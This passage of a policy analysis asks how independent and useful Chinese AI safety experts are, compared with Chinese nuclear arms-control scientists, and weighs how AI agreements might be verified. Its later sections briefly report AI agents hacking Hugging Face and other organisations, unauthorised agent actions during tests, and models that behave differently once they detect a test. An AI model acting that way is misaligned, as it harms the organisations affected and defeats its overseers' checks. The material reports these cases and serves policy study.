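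Corvino argues that these rules push people into established institutions. As a result, few people can spend years on an idea that universities, ministries and companies all dislike. Independent thinking is still possible, though, and a professor with a secure salary may have more freedom than someone who needs a new grant every year.

### What Yao's warning proves

Andrew Yao's remark that humans could be "eliminated" is the most quoted example of Chinese frankness about AI. He made it at a state-backed conference in 2024, which shows that the subject wasn't forbidden. China's UN ambassador had already warned about AI, so Yao wasn't challenging the government by calling AI dangerous. He also didn't blame a ministry or ask a Chinese company to stop anything. Few researchers have his standing, so a young one couldn't assume that the same words would be safe.

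Official settings can produce serious work. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organises, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University presented a proposal for managing frontier risks worldwide, with contributions from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts, as AI Safety in China reported. The proposal gave the United Nations the central role, which Beijing also favours. The experts may have chosen the UN on its merits, but we can't tell from this example what would have happened if they had preferred a body that China disliked.

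Arguments over rules are better evidence of open disagreement. Scholars opposed parts of the CAC's 2023 draft rules on generative AI, and Zhang Linghan and Kwan Yee Ng have each pointed out gaps in Chinese rules or draft standards. But Chinese officials often invite such comments. Opposing a settled policy is riskier, and the argument over slowing down AI came closer to that.

### The dispute over slowing down

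On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

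Xinhua's Chinese report is worded a little differently, with Guo objecting to people spreading "various threat narratives". The journalist had asked about the slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security, so Guo could have meant warnings about AI, warnings about China, or both. He said nothing directly about how fast AI should develop. This left Chinese experts some room to support slower development without contradicting his words, but the headline, which referred to narratives about an AI threat, would have made most of them cautious.

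The timing probably added to that caution. The minister of state security had published his essay on AI risks the day before, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay didn't mention human extinction.

The experts quoted in state media that week supported the ministry. In the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Xin Qiang, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, and Ma Jihua, a technology analyst. Xin also raised a safety concern, that Washington's wish to contain China would push long-term risks aside. Two days later, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that experts thought both sides of the American debate wanted to hold China back. Neither Xin nor Ma works for any of the six bodies. A state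 newspaper chooses whom to quote, so these articles are better evidence of the official line than of what safety researchers thought.

Before September, several leading specialists had backed ideas that would slow some kinds of AI work, including the 2024 red line against unapproved self-improvement. After Guo's remarks, Concordia AI still covered the American proposal in its newsletter of 23 September, and its leaders discussed a coordinated slowdown in the United States in October. But no one at the six bodies is known to have publicly told the ministry that it was wrong.

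The fullest Chinese debate came on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong that Tsinghua co-hosted. Amodei and Altman had just published essays in which they said their companies had slowed some of their work. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the *South China Morning Post*'s reporting from the forum. Gao Wen, the Shenzhen laboratory director who once briefed the Politburo, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Gao's objection to restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another".

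Gao did want restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals. This is closer to Amodei's position than the headlines suggest, because Amodei proposed a speed limit on self-improving AI in his latest essay. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute in Tianjin, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist, and said companies should be legally required to report incidents.

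Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that companies building the leading models might not know in advance when one would cross the limits set for it. If he is right, Gao's approach has a serious problem, because restricting only the systems that will rewrite their goals requires knowing which ones they are. Xue didn't draw that conclusion in the published accounts or call for a slowdown. But his remark comes closer to disagreement than any other from someone in the six bodies, and he is one of the best connected people in them.

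A Chinese scientist could easily have rejected Amodei's proposal sincerely because, according to Chen, Amodei wanted any slowdown by democracies to preserve the American lead over China. But Amodei was also contradicting his own president. Donald Trump wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Lee reports that Trump described this as China's position too. No head of a Chinese AI company or laboratory is known to have argued with Xi's government in the same way. Amodei runs a private company, though, and a government scientist in Washington might also have kept quiet.

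### What can silence prove?

People stay silent because they agree, because they are afraid, or because the subject bores them. Some object in private. Silence is stronger evidence of agreement when someone who disagreed would have been likely to speak.

Suppose a foreign observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular professor disagrees with the foreign ministry. If 60% of professors who disagreed would say so in public, the professor's silence should lower that estimate to about 29%. If only 5% would say so, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Nobody knows the real figure for China, but on a question on which the ministry has already taken a position, it is probably much closer to 5% than to 60%.

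An expert's silence on a subject is more informative when the subject is safe to discuss. In January 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, the popular Chinese technology account AI Era published a faithful summary. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) finds that such essays are surprisingly well received in Chinese technology media. So if an AI scientist never mentions loss of control, censorship is an unlikely reason, and lack of interest is a better guess. It is much harder to tell why a scientist who discusses loss of control never criticises the government's response.

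Public agreement has the same weakness. Gao may believe that development comes first, as many engineers everywhere do, but he would have had good reason to say so even if he didn't. Foreigners can learn more by following what one person says over time. Xue signed warnings about loss of control in 2024 and 2025 and was still raising the problem in December 2026, after the ministry's statement. His suddenly dropping the subject in September would have been a much better sign of pressure than the silence of someone who had never raised it.

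### Where safety and sales conflict

Open-weight models are a good test of the experts' independence because the most cautious safety advice could hurt China's best-known AI companies, which gain users around the world from open releases. The government also benefits, and Xi himself has praised open source. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open releases widen the market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds that people who build on Chinese models may come to see China more favourably.

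Several prominent experts agree with him, including Fu Ying. ChinaTalk quotes Xue as saying that open source "should be encouraged", since large companies can still make money from the products they build on top of a model. A draft AI law written by scholars in March 2024 would have exempted some open-source models from many of its duties. These views suit Chinese business, but plenty of Western researchers hold them too, so they aren't evidence that anyone was following orders.

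Others have been more critical. Brian Tse and his co-authors wanted stricter limits for open models than for closed ones. On 30 September 2026, Concordia AI asked in a newsletter headline whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. This took some confidence, because the foreign ministry had called for "open and inclusive" development two weeks earlier. But it was hardly dissent, since the standards committee had been raising the same concern for some time. Sheehan and Singer treat the abuse of open-source models and loss of control as the two growing worries in the committee's 2025 framework.

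Officials don't seem to have decided whether to restrict open-weight models. *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought new rules might be close. The same month, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may sort models into tiers and treat them differently, which would let it keep most of the commercial benefit.

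The experts have used this uncertainty to argue for conditions such as stricter testing and delays before release. None of the six bodies appears to have asked a named Chinese company not to publish a particular model. Such a request would be a much stronger sign of independence, because it would clearly hurt the company, which could complain to a ministry.

### Does access cost candour?

Critics of the official experts think these experts keep their influence by saying less. An adviser who wants a minister to keep listening learns which proposals annoy him and stops making them. After a few years, the adviser may no longer notice the habit. Foreigners then hear a version of Chinese opinion that leaves out the sharpest criticism, and may mistake it for what Chinese scientists really think.

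The history of CnAISDA gives this argument some support. The Carnegie Endowment believes that CnAISDA's founders were genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but they designed it to fit China's domestic politics, without power over Chinese companies. The China Media Project found that two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the standards that put "core socialist values" first. They may have accepted this as a compromise that gave them a say in the technical parts, or they may not have minded.

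Xue's behaviour in Hong Kong fits the argument less well, because he advises the State Council yet raised a harder problem than Gong did. People outside the system can be frank without achieving much. The DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu wrote an unusually open essay about the AI race, but there is no sign that it changed anything at his company.

The usual reply is that foreign negotiators need people who can speak for the state. For example, an American official might want China to report accidents involving AI agents. An outspoken professor in Beijing might support the idea, but she can't say whether MIIT would order companies to do it. A CAICT expert might answer that the ministry would accept reports of cyberattacks but not of failed safety tests. That answer would be useful to the American even if the expert privately thought the ministry was wrong.

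This reply is convincing about policy but much weaker about facts. The American needs to know that the CAICT expert would report a bad test result accurately, but she doesn't need him to criticise his minister. CAICT's habit of publishing scores without names is therefore a bigger problem for her than its loyalty to MIIT. An official expert who is useless as a critic could still be a good partner, as long as both sides can check the measurements.

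### Did independence make the nuclear scientists useful?

By any public measure, China's nuclear arms control experts were less free than today's AI specialists. They were state employees bound by secrecy, and Zhu Guangya closely managed their talks with the Americans. Wolfgang Panofsky knew they weren't independent but went ahead with the talks.

He and his colleagues learned a good deal from it. Because Zhu's team had official approval to speak, the Americans could treat its views as a fair guide to what the Chinese weapons programme wanted. In 1994, Du Xiangwan correctly forecast that China would sign after a few more tests. An independent Chinese physicist might have criticised the testing but would have been less likely to know the plan.

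The same scientists could not speak openly about what they were doing at the time. Siegfried Hecker's hosts at Mianyang, for example, didn't tell him about the nuclear test that took place the week he visited. Although what they said about China's aims was reliable, they didn't disclose its actions. Such limited disclosure was tolerable for a treaty that would have its own monitoring stations, but it would be a poor basis for an AI incident channel, where the other side needs to know quickly what has happened.

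The nuclear experts did need the freedom to tell their own leaders unpleasant things, such as that a complete test ban was coming. AI specialists may be equally frank with ministers in private, but outsiders can't see those conversations, and neither group's public record is a good guide to what its members tell their leaders.

| Indicator of independence | Nuclear experts, 1986–1999 | AI safety specialists, to December 2026 |
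|---|---|---|
| Appointments and money | Low | Low for the official bodies, moderate for Concordia AI |
| Unwelcome findings | Low | Moderate |
| Open disagreement with Beijing | Low | Low, though they criticise drafts and gaps in the rules |

The AI specialists score higher mainly because they publish. Zeng's team reported a weakness in a DeepSeek model, and foreigners could download the model and check the result. No Chinese weapons scientist could have published the faults of a Chinese warhead. But the AI findings concern companies' products, mostly ones already on sale or free to download. A published finding that a ministry had approved a dangerous model, or that a laboratory had hidden an accident, would raise the score much more.

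## Where does the comparison with nuclear scientists break down?

Zhu Guangya's colleagues knew from their own work what China would lose under a ban on nuclear tests. The AI safety bodies don't know China's best AI models as well as those scientists knew the weapons, because companies build the models. An AI agreement would also be harder to check than a test ban, and the two governments haven't begun to negotiate one. But the AI specialists publish much more than the weapons scientists did and have many more foreign contacts.

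### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons?

The comparison appeals to people who want strong international controls. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University disagree with several of them in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). Yoshua Bengio wanted governments to control AI much as they control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison recommended learning from nuclear arms control to stop an AI arms race. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for an AI regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

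Others borrow only inspection methods from the nuclear case. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, relates each of the agency's tools to AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that inspection technology made nuclear agreements possible and could do the same for AI.

Critics usually reply that AI is too widespread. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) calls AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" because it is general-purpose software designed for mass use. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that tens of firms in many countries develop AI, and recommends norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to tightly control the technology. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that the comparison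 inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to count and cap AI like a class of weapons. It also argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. Two months later, Beijing rejected a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

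Su and Jia think AI is more like solar power than nuclear power, because it develops through open sharing and becomes valuable only when many people use it. They also warn against treating China as a new Soviet Union, since the Chinese and American economies depend on each other and many other countries matter. They add that if governments announced a nuclear-style regime for AI, countries might rush to develop what they could before the rules took effect. These arguments suit China, which opposes American export controls and benefits from open models, but the Western critics reach similar conclusions without that motive.

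Most of this debate is about whether to copy nuclear treaties, but the experts behind a treaty can be a good model for AI experts even if the treaty itself is a poor model for AI. *Proving the Negative*, by the Canadian AI professor Mark Daley (2026), calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Daley thinks arms control can teach people how to inspect a rival without exposing too many secrets. But it doesn't show that AI rivals will want restraint, especially if the leader expects a lasting advantage.

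### Can the safety bodies see what they would negotiate about?

In 1988 Hu Side could explain what Chinese nuclear weapons designers would still learn from tests limited to 1 kiloton, because he was one of them. If an American negotiator now proposed that both countries declare every AI training run above a certain size, the Chinese side would need to know how large its companies' next runs would be and whether smaller runs could achieve the same result. CAICT, the Tsinghua centres and Concordia AI would have to get those answers from engineers at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

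Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw a basic difference between the two technologies, since states developed and tightly controlled nuclear weapons while private companies lead AI research. For example, the private company Moonshot developed Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked third on one index of leading models, behind two from Anthropic, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

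Anyone can download Kimi K3, so the Shanghai laboratory can study the model as closely as it likes. But the weights don't show how much computing the training took, which experiments failed, what Moonshot plans next, or how models that a company uses internally but hasn't released behave. METR found some of the most worrying behaviour at American companies in such unreleased models.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where much of the knowledge is in companies and universities but the power to act is in government. Xiao Qian works at Fu Ying's centre, so this is partly an admission about her own position. Although both governments have this problem, the American government's institute tests models through the companies that make them, while in China the kind of early access that Z.AI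 gave its security partners is still unusual.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du explain in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that a company reporting a failure makes everyone else safer but bears the consequences itself, and may reveal its weaknesses to attackers. The Chinese government could order companies to brief its negotiators, and company engineers already help to draft standards. Zhu's group needed no such order because it included the weapons designers.

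One advantage of CAICT's separation from the AI developers is that it has no frontier model of its own to protect, though its ministry has an industry to promote. China's weapons scientists were advising on limits to their own work, and Hu's proposal to cap the number of tests would have required them to give up almost nothing. On the whole, though, the Chinese AI experts are less useful to a foreign negotiator because companies control the knowledge. The experts can speak with authority about models already released, but much less about the ones an agreement would try to limit.

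### What would inspectors have to check?

Instruments in other countries can record the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, but scientists in the early 1960s couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert, because each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. The two governments failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

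A large AI training run also leaves traces, since it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Outsiders can find the data centre but can't easily tell what the chips are doing. Daley compares the problem with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

He imagines an agreement in which China and the United States declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. National laws would require companies to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving evidence. A joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if something didn't match.

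*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such rules. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Together with Daley's example, these methods suggest three main things to inspect.

| What to check | How inspectors might do it | What makes it difficult |
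|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Compare company records with electricity use and chip activity | Companies can split a run between sites or learn to train with less computing |
| Chips | Keep inventories and attach monitoring devices | A country can hide a data centre, and the same chips also do permitted work |
| Test results | Repeat the tests and confirm that the tested model is the one in use | A model may behave differently when it detects a test |

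*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an unofficial draft treaty, proposes one way to distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips training a large model together must exchange data constantly, while chips answering customers' questions need to exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hinder training but leave chatbots running. The draft would also let an international council disable chips remotely if it couldn't confirm compliance, which neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept.

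Specialists disagree about how soon verification could work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice, given enough political will. Brundage thinks significant further research is needed before states can confidently check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds that methods for proving how a company trained a model still need research. The optimistic view is most plausible for simple measures, such as counting chips and visiting known sites.

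Limits on computing would also go out of date as developers learned to get the same results with less, whereas a 1-kiloton explosion is the same size in any year. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a run at one-eighth of the limit would produce a model as capable as the one the limit was designed to catch.

Inspection can also help a rival spy. Records of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how much computing China could mobilise in a crisis. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government restricts access to protect its secrets, the other side becomes more suspicious, and its politicians demand more access. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make rules credible without exposing secrets. Daley considers such tools unproven against a hostile state.

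All this makes Chinese experts more necessary than their nuclear predecessors were. The United States could monitor Chinese nuclear tests without China's help, but it can't read the records of a Chinese data centre without it. Whether the experts are ready for that role depends on how much they have worked on inspection.

### What have Chinese researchers published on verification?

The fullest Chinese argument for verifying AI safety comes from Dong (2026), another scholar at Fu's centre. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues that cooperation should come before rebuilding trust, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections when trust was scarce. Dong wants independent testers to check models for attack code, dangerous knowledge and deception before release. After release, secure records would show which model ran, what tools it used and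 what it did.

Dong acknowledges that governments will still argue over red lines and the origin of test data, and that models change quickly and may detect when they are being tested. Checks therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. This goes further than most Chinese official statements, which call for AI to stay under control without explaining how foreigners could confirm that it does.

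But Dong's proposals cover models, not chips or training runs. Testing models would put both countries in a similar position, while listing chips would reveal how much computing power China has, which is sensitive because of American export controls. If Chinese officials think the same way, negotiators should expect more progress on shared tests than on limits on computing power.

Dong also writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of limited tasks, and Daley cites recent work that reduced such leaks in six of them, but nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole agreement.

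According to AI Safety in China, the November 2025 report that Zeng Yi co-led for the World Internet Conference proposed shared testing platforms and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments. A country would need a way to confirm that the other side had stopped, but none of the six bodies appears to have published a detailed technical plan for checking that.

China's nuclear researchers have more experience with this kind of problem. In April 2025, scientists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published an AI system that distinguishes real warheads from decoys, as The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports. They built it on a method that Chinese and American scientists had jointly proposed more than a decade earlier. The system can't inspect AI, but its developers had to work out how to check a secret object with sensitive data. Someone inspecting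 an AI company's training records would face a similar task.

There is no public sign that the AI safety bodies work with these scientists, though they could, since the foreign ministry's arms control department already handles both subjects. For now, a foreign negotiator would find many people in China who can test a model but few who have published ideas on how to monitor a training run, so China's expert base for monitoring is weaker in AI than in nuclear arms control.

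### What are the AI experts preparing for?

The test ban talks gave Chinese specialists a draft to debate, a target date of 1996 and a delegation that needed their answers. The talks also built on the work of an international Group of Scientific Experts, which had spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, though he doubts there is time for 20 years of such work on AI.

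Today's specialists can prepare for a government dialogue and a planned incident channel, but they have no official draft agreement to work from. The unofficial treaty is closest in form to one, but it would ban the large training runs that both governments want to continue. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written before the September summit, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel said that details of the new dialogue were scant and that nothing guaranteed serious technical talks. He noted that some past efforts had turned into "energetic airings of grievances" and that unrelated issues had derailed others.

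Xiao made a similar complaint about her own government that month. Beijing had asked for technical discussions but had not published a clear agenda, so the United States was shaping much of it. Experts tend to write general frameworks when negotiators don't ask them a specific question. Zou Yunhua's delegation had to settle how many votes an inspection would need, but no one has yet publicly asked a Chinese AI specialist for anything so exact.

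Xiao's proposals would give the specialists more definite work. She wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, and a voluntary "negative list" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both countries consider unacceptable. Experts writing the list would have to decide, for example, whether it covers an agent that looks for flaws in a hospital's network without breaking in. Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially.

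Without a negotiation, nobody knows which of the Chinese experts can turn a principle into a workable clause, and this makes them less useful today. The lack of a negotiation is also the easiest difference to remove, since the two governments could set up a working group without first agreeing to limit anything.

### How long does their advice stay true?

Nuclear scientists advised on weapons that China had already built and tested, while AI specialists often advise on abilities that models don't have yet. As Su and Jia describe the difference, nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is, whereas nobody can fully predict what AI's dangers will be or where they will appear.

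Even good AI research can go out of date quickly. In late 2025, researchers from the Shanghai laboratory and two other institutions published PACEbench, a set of realistic hacking tests. None of the seven leading models they tested could get past real defences such as web firewalls, and the researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. By July 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had compromised three other organisations. The researchers may well have been right about the models they tested, but newer models had overtaken those. By contrast, Hu's 1988 explanation of small nuclear tests was still correct when China signed the treaty eight years later.

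These incidents have also weakened one of Su and Jia's arguments. They wrote in 2025 that the Cuban missile crisis had pushed governments towards nuclear controls and that AI had produced no comparable crisis. It still hasn't, but loss of control is no longer only a forecast. Dong cites a British report from August that recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests. Specialists can now study real failures, so negotiators can discuss something more concrete than a distant superintelligence.

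Uncertainty makes the Chinese experts, like experts elsewhere, less useful as forecasters. A negotiator would need to consult them throughout the life of an agreement, and the agreement would need a quick way to change its limits.

### What do openness and foreign ties add?

Most leading Chinese models are open, so foreigners can test them directly. American and British testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and found it roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier, according to Lawfare. If a Chinese laboratory reported that the model refused to help with cyberattacks, the testers could check that too.

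Openness can also help in an emergency. Xiao reports that an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped contain the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Because the model was open, an American platform could use it against runaway American agents without asking either government.

CAICT found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use overlapping methods, which makes comparison easier even though the tests concentrate on different subjects. Two teams that disagree about a public model can run each other's questions and find out why, which is a clear advantage for a negotiator. This advantage would shrink if Beijing restricted its best open models, or if more companies followed Alibaba and kept their strongest versions closed.

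The AI specialists also have far more foreign contacts than Zhu's small and closely managed group. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting between researchers from the American Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* notes that unofficial talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biology have quietly continued. A negotiator can therefore ask several Chinese experts the same question and compare their answers.

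Xiao nevertheless finds that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly. In 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, refused papers from certain Chinese scholars because of US sanctions and barred them from reviewing, and several Chinese scientific bodies then snubbed the event, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*.

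China's advice against travel to the United States makes company engineers especially hard to reach. A foreign negotiator may know a dozen professors in Beijing and Shanghai but no one who trained Moonshot's latest model.
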